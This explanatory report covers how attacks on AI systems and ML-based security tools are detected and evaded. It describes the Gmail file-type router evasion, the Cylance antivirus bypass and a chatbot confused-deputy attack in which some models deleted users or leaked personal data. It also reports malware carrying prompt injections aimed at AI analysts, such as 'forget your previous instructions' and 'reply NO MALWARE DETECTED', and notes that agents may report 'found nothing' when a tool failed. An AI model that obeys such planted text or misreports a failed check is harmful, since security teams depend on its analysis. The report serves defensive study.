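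The researchers adapted only the rules that their recordings could support, and they did not tune them. A security team would soon switch off a rule that fired in every session. Only two rules distinguished malicious sessions from harmless ones even slightly. One, for connections to unusual network ports, fired in 13.4% of malicious sessions and 4.6% of harmless ones. The other, for connections to a reserved range of test addresses, fired in 2.7% of malicious sessions and no harmless ones. The second result provides little evidence about real attacks, because the researchers used the reserved addresses as stand-ins for an attacker's server.

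System calls contain useful evidence of some attacks. King and colleagues trained their own detectors and scored them on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation of malicious from harmless sessions. When a tampered tool secretly copied data to a log, detectors using system calls averaged 0.976, while those using the conversation and tool descriptions averaged 0.586. When the attacker instead planted instructions in a reference document, detectors using system calls averaged 0.703 and those using the text averaged 0.906. The second attack changed only what the agent read and wrote, so it left little trace in the operating system.

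### Attacks through authorised accounts

The competitor who copies the price model has paid for an account and logs in with the right password. The spammer who clicks "not spam" is a registered user of the webmail service. Tools that look for stolen passwords or unauthorised access detect neither attack, because both people are using the service as customers are supposed to.

With an agent, the attacker may not even need an account. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, built a deliberately insecure concert-ticket website for testing. Its chatbot had one tool, which fetched any web address the model gave it. The site's administrative interface accepted requests only from the machine it ran on, so an outside attacker could not reach it directly. The chatbot had access because it ran on that same machine, which made this an example of the "confused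 deputy" problem.

The researchers tested the site with seven language models in April 2026, running each attack ten times. When the chatbot's instructions did not restrict which web addresses it could fetch, five models carried out an attacker's request to change the site's data, for example by deleting a user, in all ten attempts. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused every time. In another test, an attacker hid an instruction in a concert review, and a different customer then asked the chatbot about the concert. The chatbot now had a list of permitted web addresses, but Llama 3.3 70B still followed the hidden instruction and gave out users' addresses and phone numbers in all ten attempts, while the other six models never did.

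Newer models were therefore much harder to mislead, at least with these simple attacks, which the researchers had not tried to optimise against them. But when an attack did work, conventional tools would have had little evidence of it. The request to the administrative interface never left the machine, so a monitor at the network boundary could not have recorded it. The server's log would have shown a successful request from an authorised program.

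### What the logs leave out

Suppose the marketplace learns a week later that someone sold a knife on its site. A typical web server log records the time of the upload, the seller's network address, the page requested, a success code and the file size. But to work out what happened, an investigator would also need the original photograph, its score and the version of the model that produced the score. If the company has since retrained the model, the new version may well block the same photograph, and the investigator could wrongly conclude that the filter had worked.

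The marketplace needs scores to look for sellers whose photographs keep scoring just below the threshold, and it needs the inputs to tell whether ten rejected uploads were ten different products or ten attempts to get the same one approved.

The records that security teams use by default reflect older threats. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques that many security teams use to plan their monitoring. The October 2026 release includes new techniques involving AI and has 106 types of record for detecting attacks on company systems, including process creation, file access, network connections, logins and the content of application logs (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). A model's inputs and scores would fall under application logs, but only if the developers had programmed the application to log them. MITRE keeps a separate catalogue, ATLAS, for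 attacks on AI systems. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) explain in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that traditional security models remain essential but do not fully capture the new kinds of attack that AI introduces.

For AI agents, the most important missing record is often the user's request. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for monitoring agents at the ride-hailing company Uber. In one example, a user asks an agent to summarise a support ticket, and the agent reads the user's login keys and sends a web request. An endpoint product can record both actions, but either could be part of a legitimate task. They look suspicious only when compared with the request for a summary. Much of the missing information was already on employees' laptops, in files where the agent programs stored their conversations, and Uber wrote software to collect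 it every hour.

Some companies don't know which agents their employees use. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a software inventory misses agents that have no installer and doesn't show whether anyone uses the products it lists. Microsoft Defender for Endpoint now identifies agents by their running processes, which shows that an agent is active on a laptop, but a process name alone doesn't show what the agent has read.

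There are also good reasons not to log everything. If the marketplace received 10 million photographs a day at 2 megabytes each, it would need 20 terabytes of new storage every day. Prompts can contain passwords, medical details or business secrets, so a complete log would be worth stealing. Li and colleagues report that Uber removes secrets from its records where possible, allows only security staff to access them and keeps the data for 13 months.

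### Poisoning may take months to have an effect

The spammer marks the advertisements "not spam" in January. The provider trains a new filter in March, and the spammer starts the real campaign in June. By then, a company that keeps its logs for 90 days has deleted the record of the clicks. Even if the record survives, an investigator has to connect a rise in spam in June with a few hundred accounts that did nothing obviously wrong in January. SIEM systems usually link events that happen within minutes or days of each other and share something, such as a user name or network address, but the January clicks and the June emails are five months apart and may have nothing in common.

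Training also makes the attack hard to trace, because it combines millions of examples into one set of weights and the finished model has no record of which examples made "winner" count for less. If the attack planted a backdoor, the provider may see no change in the model's behavior until someone uses the trigger.

Agents with long-term memory can have the same problem over shorter periods. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a scenario in which a forged request stores an attacker's text in an agent's memory. The agent retrieves the text in a later conversation, when the request that put it there is no longer visible.

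### Why even an accurate detector raises too many false alarms

Anomaly detection doesn't rely on attacks having a fixed pattern, but its main difficulty is that attacks can be so rare that most alarms are false. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks, and a detector catches 99% of attacks while raising a false alarm for only 0.1% of harmless requests. It would catch 99 attacks and flag about 10,000 harmless requests, so just under 1% of its alarms would be real. If an analyst needs five minutes per alarm, checking one day's alarms would take about 840 hours, or 105 people working eight hours each.

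In general, if p is the proportion of requests that are attacks, d the proportion of attacks the detector catches and f its false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f).

When attacks are rare, the false-alarm rate f matters far more than the detection rate d. In this example, perfect detection would add only one real alarm a day. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 would leave about 100 false alarms a day, so half of all alarms would be real.

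Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about conventional intrusions. He imagined a small site whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day and which suffers two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be real. With a more realistic detection rate of 70% and the same false-alarm rate, 58% of the alarms would be real. At 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% would be.

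Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most people would stop trusting a system well before half its alarms were false. He did not expect the problem to go away, because faster computers produce more records, and intrusions were unlikely to increase at the same rate.

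A defender can reduce false alarms by judging larger units, such as accounts, instead of single requests. If 200,000 accounts sent the 10 million requests and the detector judged each account once a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean 200 false alarms a day. This could work for extraction, where the account as a whole may look unusual. It wouldn't help much with a seller who uploads one altered photograph among fifty unaltered ones.

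Uber's analysts reviewed alerts from a system designed for AI agents and judged 34% to be real problems and 49% to be false alarms. The remaining 17% were real detections of harmless activity, mostly by the company's own security testers. The most common real problem was an exposed password or key, which happens much more often than an attack.

The calculation assumes an accurate detector, which is hard to build. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why organisations rarely used machine learning to find network anomalies despite extensive research. One reason was that mistakes do more harm in intrusion detection than in product recommendation, because every false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can do serious damage. Normal network activity also varies enormously, and an unusual event is not necessarily an attack.

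The inputs to a model can vary even more. Two unaltered photographs of different kitchens will differ in most pixels by much more than the 0.03 that the seller needs, and people ask a chatbot about almost anything. An attacker can also manipulate the baseline by teaching an anomaly detector to accept his activity as normal, as Axelsson mentions. In machine learning, this is called a poisoning attack.

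### What standard tools do catch

A model runs on ordinary computers, and many ways of harming an AI system are ordinary intrusions. A vulnerability scanner, which checks a company's machines for known weaknesses, can find a model server that anyone on the internet can reach without a password. Endpoint monitoring may detect someone copying the file that contains a model's parameters. Some model file formats can include code that runs when a user loads the model, and scanners can search for it before anyone opens the file.

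Signatures work well for detecting passwords and access keys because many have a recognisable format. Uber added a simple check to its employees' coding assistants that searches each prompt for strings that look like secrets and can block the prompt before it reaches the model. Li and colleagues report that 206 of its 212 detections were correct. Most were employees' mistakes rather than attacks, but an exposed key can give an intruder access to a model or its training data. Li and colleagues also found that simple checks miss attacks that can only be recognised by considering what a tool does and why the agent is using it.

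Conventional controls can also stop some of the consequences of prompt injection. On the ticket website, blocking the chatbot's requests to internal addresses would have protected the administrative interface even if the model followed every instruction. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend blocking all outgoing connections except those to approved destinations. Filters on incoming requests are less dependable. The researchers describe a demonstration on DeepSeek's chatbot in which the user's message contained an encoded malicious script. The model decoded it, and the web page displayed the result in a way that made the browser run it. A firewall that searched the incoming message for a script might have found only a string of letters and numbers. Checking the model's output before displaying it would have been more effective.

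Finally, tools that count requests can detect a fast extraction or query attack but can miss a slow one spread across many accounts. If the competitor sent 30,000 photographs to the used-car website in one hour, the site would receive more than eight a second from a single customer, and almost any rate limit would stop them. If the competitor spread the same photographs over 100 accounts and 30 days, each account would send ten a day, about as many as a small car dealer might. Evasion needs even less traffic, since recent query attacks typically take fewer than 1,000 requests, which an attacker with ten accounts could send in ten days at the same rate.

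## Can security products that use machine learning be fooled themselves?

Many antivirus products, spam filters and intrusion detectors use machine learning models, and researchers have fooled several of them. A malicious file that gets past the model can then steal passwords or damage a computer, so an evasion attack on a security product allows a conventional attack to follow.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues tested Gmail's malware defences. Most of the researchers worked at Google or Google DeepMind, and they had the Gmail team's permission.

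### How Gmail chooses a malware scanner

Gmail scans billions of emails a day, and running every advanced detector on every attachment would be too slow and expensive, so it checks attachments in stages. The first is a fast signature check. If that finds nothing, a second stage identifies the file type and sends the file to a scanner for that type, such as one for PDFs or Windows programs, which looks for less obvious malware.

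The second stage includes Magika, an open-source neural network that Google trained to recognise file types. Older tools mostly check the first few bytes of a file against simple rules. Magika reads 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file, and gives a probability for each of 113 file types. According to Google, switching to Magika let it scan 11% more files with its specialised detectors for malicious documents.

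Magika identifies a file's type so that the right scanner can check it. It does not judge whether the file is malicious, but if it mistakes a PDF for a Windows program, the PDF goes to a scanner that looks for the wrong things. So an attacker can avoid the hard task of fooling the PDF scanner by fooling Magika. Magika's developers said when they published it that they had not designed it to withstand attacks.

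### Why the public model made this a white-box attack

At the time of the study, Gmail's version of Magika had the same parameters as the public version. Nasr and colleagues suspected this and checked it by sending several files through Gmail and comparing the results. Anyone could have downloaded the model, computed its gradients and prepared adversarial examples on their own computer. Tools that count requests would not have detected this, because it required almost no contact with Gmail.

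The researchers adapted a search method developed for attacks on language models. It uses the gradient to find the bytes with the most influence on the answer, tries other values for them, keeps the best change and repeats. In a first test, they ignored whether the altered files would still work. Changing five bytes made Magika misclassify 90% of 1,130 files, ten of each type.

They then allowed changes only in places that do not affect how a file works, such as comments in a PDF or file names in a ZIP archive. For seven common formats, they had to change 13 bytes to succeed 90% of the time, and with more changes they succeeded every time. Word and Excel files required the most changes. Keeping the files intact meant changing only a few more bytes.

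Thirteen bytes is about 0.8% of the 1,536 bytes that Magika reads, a proportion in line with attacks on other models. It is a much smaller share of the full file in many of the tests, where files were several megabytes long. The researchers acknowledge that the number of bytes is an imperfect measure of difficulty, because an attacker could change a thousand bytes as long as the file still worked.

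### From a wrong file type to a delivered email

The 90% is the share of files that Magika misclassified, not the share of malware that would have got through Gmail. Nasr and colleagues report a single proof of concept for the whole pipeline, in which they emailed a malicious PDF to another of their own accounts and Gmail delivered it.

The researchers had chosen a file that popular antivirus scanners did not detect, so Gmail's signature check was unlikely to stop it. They also altered it to get past older tools for recognising file types and removed ".pdf" from its name. Gmail appeared to send any file with that ending straight to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's output, so a simple rule already blocked this route for PDFs with normal names.

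A file without an extension is also less useful to an attacker, because the recipient's computer may not know how to open it. The researchers' PDF opened normally on Ubuntu 22, a version of the Linux operating system, but on other systems an attacker might have to persuade the victim to rename the file. The team confirmed that the malicious function survived in the proof-of-concept files, but did not confirm this for every format. The result is strong evidence that the router was weak, but it gives no estimate of how much real malware could have reached users.

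### Defending the router with a secret key

One remedy is to train a new model for Gmail and keep its parameters secret, which forces outsiders to use a transfer attack. Nasr and colleagues tested this by retraining Magika from a different random starting point. An attack that used one substitute model and changed ten bytes succeeded only 35% of the time. But when they trained many substitutes and searched for changes that fooled all of them at once, the success rate came close to that of the white-box attack.

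A different network design also made the attack harder, but using more substitutes improved the results. The researchers then had the private model read its 1,536 bytes from secret positions in the file. A large set of substitutes raised the success rate above 90% again, and an attacker could reduce the work by sending test files and inferring the positions from the model's answers.

Adversarial training had a different drawback. Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% when the training covered changes of up to ten bytes, and to below 90% when it covered up to 15. Even a small drop matters in a service with so many users. Attackers who changed more bytes than the training had covered still succeeded almost every time.

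The defence Google adopted uses part of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which scrambles data in blocks of 16 bytes using a secret key and several rounds of substitution and mixing. Gmail's version of Magika applies one round to the bytes before they reach the neural network, which learns to recognise file types from the scrambled bytes. More rounds would destroy too many of the patterns the network uses. Someone without the key cannot calculate how a change to the file will alter the network's input, so the gradients of the public model are little help in designing an attack. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

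To test the defence, the researchers assumed an attacker who knew the method but not the key and could train 512 substitute models, each with a different key. Changing 50 bytes fooled the defended model in only 20% of cases. Google's engineers then deployed the defence in Gmail.

The improvement from 90% with 13 bytes to 20% with 50 can't all be attributed to the encryption step, because the attacker in the first test had the model's parameters and the attacker in the second did not. The privately retrained models are a fairer comparison. The secret key still protected much better than private retraining, where using many substitutes restored most of the attack's success.

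Conventional security also relies on small secrets, such as encryption keys, and assumes that attackers know everything else. But replacing a leaked key here would mean training a new model, because the existing one was trained on bytes scrambled with the old key. An attacker who obtained both the key and the model's parameters could again mount a white-box attack. Nasr and colleagues accept that an attacker who can make many queries could succeed, and that changing many bytes at random still causes some errors. They wanted the router to no longer be the weakest part of Gmail's defences.

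### Cylance's antivirus and the video game

Antivirus software that runs on customers' computers may include its machine learning model, so anyone who has the product can study the model even if the company never published it. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how Skylight Cyber, an Australian security company, studied the model in the antivirus product of Cylance, which BlackBerry owned.

Skylight's researchers, who wrote that they were not AI experts, found that they could run Cylance's scoring component on any file. It gave scores from -1,000 for the most malicious files to +1,000 for the most harmless. The score depended on 7,000 features, many of which recorded whether the file contained certain pieces of text. An attacker can easily add text to the end of a program without breaking it, just as Biggio and colleagues could easily add content to the PDF files they attacked.

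The researchers looked for text that would improve a file's score by checking the product's list of exceptions, which could override the model for certain families of programs. One entry was for a popular online game. The researchers suspected that Cylance had also retrained the model to classify the game as harmless, which might have made it give better scores to any file containing the game's text. Without computing any gradients, they raised the score of Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords from Windows computers, from -852 to +999 by adding such text.

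The same text worked for all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and for nearly 90% of a larger set of 384. The researchers ran modified programs on machines protected by Cylance to check that no other part of the product stopped them. This is broader evidence about a whole product than the Gmail study provides, because that study followed only one file to an inbox.

Cylance disputed the term "universal bypass", according to the trade publication SC Media. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) reports that the company's internal tests found a success rate of 50%. But the method required so little skill and effort that even this lower rate would have been useful to an attacker, who could try another malicious program if the first still triggered an alarm.

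Cylance learned of the problem on 18 July 2019 and began distributing a patch three days later. BlackBerry (2019) said that the company had added checks for manipulated features, strengthened the model, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. In September, Skylight reported that the method still worked on the home edition and said it had been unable to verify the fix for businesses.

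CERT/CC expected no easy fix for the underlying weakness. It thought attackers could almost certainly exploit the remaining features in similar ways, and it advised makers of security products to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning. Gmail's rule for files ending in ".pdf" shows how this combination can help.

### Proofpoint's visible email scores

Attackers who cannot obtain a model may still be able to fool it by studying its outputs. Proofpoint's filter for companies' incoming email wrote its scores into each email's header, the technical information that mail programs normally hide. Pearce and Landers (2019), in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, collected scored emails and used them to train a copy of the model. An attacker could study the copy to learn which words improve a score, then write emails accordingly. This method combines model extraction with a transfer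 attack.

Outsiders could see the scores in bounce messages. If the filter accepted an email for an employee who did not exist, another mail server behind it might return the message to the sender with the score still in the header.

The flaw received a CVE number, unlike the one in Cylance's product. *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), its entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, classifies the weakness as "Incorrect Comparison", an odd label for a flaw in which a product reveals its scores. As with the Face ID flaw, though, the product had an owner who could tell customers what to change.

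In *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint accepted that the flaw affected all versions of the product but rated its severity at 3.7 out of 10. The company explained that the copied score was an intermediate result in spam detection, and that the product did not use it directly to block spam or at all to detect malware. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers also had a newer filter that adjusted its scoring for each recipient in real time. The company recommended that customers reject mail to non-existent addresses before it reached another server. Customers could also remove the scores from the headers.

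Proofpoint had a commercial interest in a low rating, but its objection about the intermediate score is reasonable. Even a perfect copy of one component does not predict how the full product will handle an email. An attacker would also need to know how the other filters responded, and the copy would lose accuracy as those filters changed.

### Would altered network traffic still work as an attack?

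Intrusion detectors based on machine learning usually summarise each connection in features such as its duration, number of packets (the small units in which networks carry data) and total bytes. Researchers often attack these detectors by changing the numbers directly, without producing any traffic.

Suppose a connection has 10 packets and 5,000 bytes, so the average packet has 500 bytes. An attack calculation lowers the average to 300 and leaves the other two numbers unchanged. The detector might now classify the record as harmless, but no real connection could produce it, because 10 packets averaging 300 bytes add up to only 3,000 bytes.

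Consistent numbers do not guarantee a working attack either. In a flooding attack, someone overloads a server by sending it more requests than it can handle. Sending far fewer requests would make the traffic look normal but would no longer overload the server. Slowing down would weaken a password-guessing attack less, since each guess would still have a chance of being right.

*Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) reviews earlier attacks on network intrusion detectors that use machine learning. According to the paper, most studies assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the detector and did not explain how the altered features stayed consistent. One team added rules for valid network protocols to its attack but left it unclear how it enforced them or checked the results. Another put altered packets back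 into a stream of traffic, which is closer to a real attack, but did not sufficiently explain how the packets kept their function.

They also question how practical common black-box methods are. They rate the real-world feasibility of a query attack against an intrusion detector as low, because it takes time and the detector's owner can easily notice the repeated attempts. They consider transfer attacks somewhat more practical, but the attacker's substitute model may differ too much from the real detector for the attack to work, especially if the attacker has no similar training data.

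Ennaji and colleagues designed their own attack to interact with the detector as little as possible. It selects sensitive features with two statistical techniques, one for detecting abrupt shifts in data and one for identifying cause and effect, and accounts for dependencies between features. They report that it evades detection with little interaction. To show that such a result holds on a real network, a researcher would have to send the altered packets and confirm both that the detector missed them and that the attack still harmed its target. Without the second check, a high evasion rate may partly reflect traffic that is useless to an attacker.

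CERT/CC wrote in its note on Cylance that there was some evidence that models remained relatively easy to deceive despite the structure of network traffic. The gaps that Ennaji and colleagues found are a reason to treat that evidence cautiously. The Gmail and Cylance studies are more convincing on this point because the researchers checked that at least some altered files still worked.

### Instructions addressed to an AI analyst

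Security teams increasingly use language models to examine suspicious files. These models can explain what a program's code does, and some also operate the analyst's tools. An attacker who writes a file can include text in it to mislead the model. Language models that sort suspicious emails have the same weakness, since the sender chooses the words.

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early example. In June 2025, an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded a malicious program to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus products. The program, which its author had named Skynet, contained a message telling an AI model to forget its previous instructions, act as a calculator and reply "NO MALWARE DETECTED".

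The message did not work. Check Point gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both continued their analysis. The program also looked unfinished. It set up resources it never used and displayed the stolen data on the infected computer instead of sending it to anyone. Despite the title of Check Point's report, nobody has tied Skynet to an attack on a particular victim, so it is better evidence of a malware author experimenting than of the technique being in use.

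Later examples come from more capable groups. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) analyses a malicious program for Apple computers that steals passwords and browser data and gives its operator remote control. SentinelLABS attributes it with high confidence to a group aligned with North Korea. The program contains 38 fake system messages about faults such as expired access, full disks and lack of memory. The messages imitate the formatting an automated analysis system might use to separate its own instructions from the file it is examining. A model that treated the messages as real errors might stop, as if its session had failed.

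SentinelLABS does not report testing the fake messages on a language model. VirusTotal's static scanners, which examine files without running them, still did not detect the program in late June 2026, a month after someone uploaded it. The messages target language models, and the program had other ways to avoid conventional detection, so the scanners' failure to detect it does not show that the messages worked.

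Attackers can also try to make the model refuse to continue. Developers train language models not to help with certain things, such as nuclear or biological weapons. In September 2026, the security company ESET reported a malicious script with a comment asking for help to build a nuclear weapon. Its report, *GuardBreaker* (2026), is named after this technique. The comment has no effect when the script runs, but is meant to make an AI scanner treat the request as its user's and refuse to examine the rest of the file. ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」* (2026), a Japanese account of the report, attributes the script to UAC-0099, a group with links to Russia that used it against a real target in Ukraine.

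The Russian magazine Xakep's article *Хакеры внедряют в малварь промпты о ядерном оружии* (2026) mentions similar text in malicious Python packages from June 2026. The attackers inserted fake instructions for making biological and nuclear weapons, apparently also to provoke a refusal. ITmedia describes another package that repeated the phrase "You're absolutely right!" tens of thousands of times. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the repetition might leave no room for the malicious code that followed.

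Fetterman (2026) calls such methods "AI-analysis evasion" in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*. The cases show that attackers expect AI tools to examine their malware, but not that the tools usually fail. Neither ITmedia nor Xakep mentions a commercial scanner that the nuclear-weapons comment stopped, and an earlier attempt failed when Check Point tested it. Success would also depend on how the scanner presents the file to the model. According to Xakep, ESET is concerned about tools that pass on the file's contents without marking them as untrusted. David C expects such marking, among other measures, to make prompt injection harder but not impossible.

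A refusal also matters less if the company has planned for it. If a scanner blocks a file only when the model reports malware, a refusal lets the file through. The scanner can instead keep every file in quarantine until the model has completed its analysis and found nothing. ESET recommends treating a missing answer as a reason for further checks and never leaving the decision to a single language model. *AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips*, a guide for analysts, similarly warns that when a tool fails or times out, an AI agent may report that the tool found nothing.

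Stricter handling creates extra work, because models also refuse or time out on harmless files, and someone has to examine those. But the attacker's text can make the attack easier to detect. The 13 changed bytes in a PDF look like any other bytes, whereas a human reader would easily notice a request for a nuclear weapon in a script's comments, and an ordinary text search could find it, at least until attackers change the wording.

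## Have criminals used adversarial techniques against deployed classifiers?

Criminals were trying to get past classifiers long before malware authors began writing messages to the AI systems that analyze their code. They blur the logos on fake login pages, distort images in ads and pad malicious programs with harmless text, and some of these methods work. There is much less evidence that they calculate their changes the way researchers usually do.

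A convincing case requires that someone other than a researcher attacked a real target, that a model was involved in the decision that went wrong, and that the attacker altered the input because of the model. A blurred logo on a phishing page could be an attempt to confuse a classifier, but the phisher may just have copied a poor-quality image. An investigator would also need to know how the attacker made the alteration to tell whether they used an optimisation method, and the finished file rarely shows this.

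### Calculation, guesswork and substitution

On the marketplace that blocks photographs of knives, a seller who uses the model's weights to work out whether to raise or lower the value of each of the 10,000 pixels has made an optimised adversarial example. A seller who smears the blade, crops off the handle and uploads the photograph again is using manual evasion. In both cases the photograph still shows a knife. In a substitution, the seller uploads a photograph of a lamp and tells buyers privately that they will receive a knife. The model's classification of the photograph is then correct, but the seller can still sell the knife through the site.

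Some attacks are hard to classify. Apruzzese and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers manipulated the step that resizes an image before it reaches an object recognition model. The resized image showed something different from the original. The model labelled the resized image correctly, so the attack succeeded against the system without causing the model to make a mistake.

The type of attack affects which defence can help. Adversarial training may help the marketplace's model withstand small calculated changes, and training on examples of smeared blades may help it with manual evasion. Neither would help with the photograph of the lamp, because the model already classifies it correctly.

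### How MITRE grades the evidence

In September 2025 MITRE added a field called "technique maturity" to ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research. It is "demonstrated" if it has worked in a realistic demonstration or a red team exercise, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. It is "realized" if a real attacker has used it in an incident involving an AI system. The ATLAS website now lets users filter techniques by these grades, which Cunningham and Dotter say should help defenders set priorities.

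The July 2026 data in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) contain 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques, which are narrower variants. *ATLAS* grades 68 of these 178 entries as realized, 92 as demonstrated and 18 as feasible.

These totals do not mean that attackers already use 38% of the methods in the research literature. ATLAS covers the whole course of an attack, including the preparations. MITRE assigns 22 of the 68 realized entries only to "Enterprise" systems and not to any type of AI, and they include phishing, the use of stolen accounts and the renting of servers. Many of the others concern prompt injection, poisoning, model extraction or tampered software. Only a few entries deal with fooling a classifier:

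| Entry in ATLAS | What it covers | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Evade AI Model | Altered inputs and deepfakes that a model misjudges | Realized |
| Craft Adversarial Data | Making altered inputs by any method | Realized |
| White-Box Optimization | Calculating the change with full access to the model | Demonstrated |
| Black-Box Optimization | Calculating it from the model's answers | Demonstrated |
| Black-Box Transfer | Calculating it on a substitute model | Demonstrated |
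| Manual Modification | Altering the input through knowledge and trial and error | Realized |
| Insert Backdoor Trigger | Adding a trigger that a poisoned model recognises | Demonstrated |
| Physical Countermeasures | Printed patterns, disguises, decoys and devices that disrupt sensors | Demonstrated |

MITRE's catalogue lists five ways to craft adversarial data and grades only manual modification as realized. According to the catalogue, real attackers have altered inputs by hand, while computed changes have worked only in tests and demonstrations.

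MITRE grades another entry, obtaining software for adversarial attacks, as "realized", but this does not establish that a criminal has used a research library for such attacks. The grade appears to contradict the point above because the entry names libraries such as CleverHans and Foolbox as examples, but the entry also covers tools that nobody designed for attacking AI.

The grades also can't distinguish common crimes from isolated ones, because one realized case is enough for the top grade. "Evade AI Model" covers both altered inputs and deepfakes, so readers can't tell from its grade which technique criminals have used. A low grade may be out of date. MITRE grades deepfake-assisted phishing as only feasible, but its entry cites reported frauds, including one that cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million.

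MITRE also publishes case studies, which numbered 33 in September 2025. LatticeFlow AI's *MITRE / ATLAS*, a company's summary of the catalogue, gives a total of 42 for version 5.4.0. The collection mixes incidents with exercises such as Skylight's test of Cylance's antivirus, so these totals are not counts of crimes. The increase may also partly reflect better reporting, since Cunningham and Dotter describe new procedures that make it easier for outsiders to submit material.

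### The search through 9,174 phishing pages

In 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues made the most thorough early search for adversarial examples in the wild. They started with the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then had more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". The attacks may have been rare, or victims may have missed them, kept them secret or described them in other words.

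The researchers therefore examined the records of the commercial phishing detector, focusing on the 40 domains phishers imitated most often. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain, which sent them to human analysts.

Two of the researchers independently checked screenshots of these pages for possible adversarial examples. They stopped when they had 100 candidates, after about 4,600 pages. The pages they rejected had confused the detector for more ordinary reasons. For example, a company had introduced a new logo, or a site such as Netflix kept changing its background, so the page looked unlike anything in the training data.

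The 100 pages contained a range of simple tricks, and many pages used more than one:

| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images | 10 |
| Patterns in the background | 8 |
| Disguised login words, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
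| Masking | 3 |

Most of these tricks interfere with optical character recognition, which converts the text in an image into machine-readable text. If the software can't read a bank's name in the logo, the detector is less likely to connect the page with that bank, but a customer in a hurry may still recognise the logo. Phishers had been using such tricks for decades, so they did not need to learn them from machine learning research.

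Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that real phishers try to evade image classifiers, with some success, and that their methods have little in common with gradient-based attacks. The first conclusion is well supported. A phisher who writes "Passwrd" on a login page is probably trying to avoid software that searches for the word "Password", because the misspelling would only make human visitors more suspicious.

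About 2% of the pages the researchers reviewed were evasive. If the other half of the collection was similar, it contained about 100 more evasive pages. These figures don't show how common evasion is among phishing pages in general, because the researchers looked only at pages on which the detector was undecided.

### What the search could have missed

Studying uncertain pages also weakens the conclusion about gradient methods. Suppose a detector blocks pages that score above 0.9, allows those below 0.1 and sends the rest to analysts. If a phisher blurs a logo and lowers a page's score from 0.95 to 0.6, the page goes to the analysts. If another phisher uses an optimisation method to get the score down to 0.02, the detector allows the page, so it never appears among the uncertain ones.

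An attacker who can compute a classifier's gradient has good reason to try to fool it completely, as Biggio and colleagues did with their PDF files. The collection of 9,174 pages was therefore more likely to contain attacks that had partly worked than ones that had worked completely. The same is true of manual evasion, so the study may have missed the most successful attacks of both kinds.

The other limit is that an image does not show how someone made it. A blurred logo could come from an optimisation program or an ordinary photo editor. Visual inspection can also miss a calculated change, because a change of 0.03 to each pixel, as in the knife example, is hard to see in a screenshot.

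Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be completely sure without asking the attacker. They call the task a "probatio diabolica", a legal term for a proof that is almost impossible to provide. They argue that blurring a logo is effective and takes little computing, so phishers have little reason to prefer a method that takes more. This is plausible, but it is an inference about motives. The researchers released the 100 screenshots, so others can check whether the pages look as simple as described.

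### Evidence that could settle how an attack was made

A 2021 phishing competition shows how much more an investigator can learn from records of the attacker's work. Contestants had to change the HTML of ten phishing pages so that the pages looked the same but got past seven detectors. The detectors returned a score for every submission, and a score below 0.1 counted as a success. The organisers recorded the number of queries and the time of each submission.

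Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, had planned to copy the detectors' models but dropped the plan because it would have required many queries, and the rules also ranked teams by how few they used. They relied on their knowledge of HTML instead and needed 320 queries, while the fourth team made 9,982.

The winners published their method, so there is good evidence of how they evaded the detectors. But Apruzzese and colleagues could only infer from the number of queries that the fourth team had automated the work. Even a complete record of queries may therefore leave doubt about the method, and a security company that finds a phishing page on the internet usually has no such record.

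A query attack leaves evidence that a defender can look for. If the marketplace had kept its uploads, it might find 800 nearly identical photographs of one knife, each with slightly different pixels, followed by one that the filter accepted. A white-box attack leaves no such evidence when the attacker prepares the input on their own computer, as anyone could have done with Gmail's public file-type model. Researchers have also begun to develop forensic methods for recognising how an altered input was made, and Apruzzese and colleagues cite two of them.

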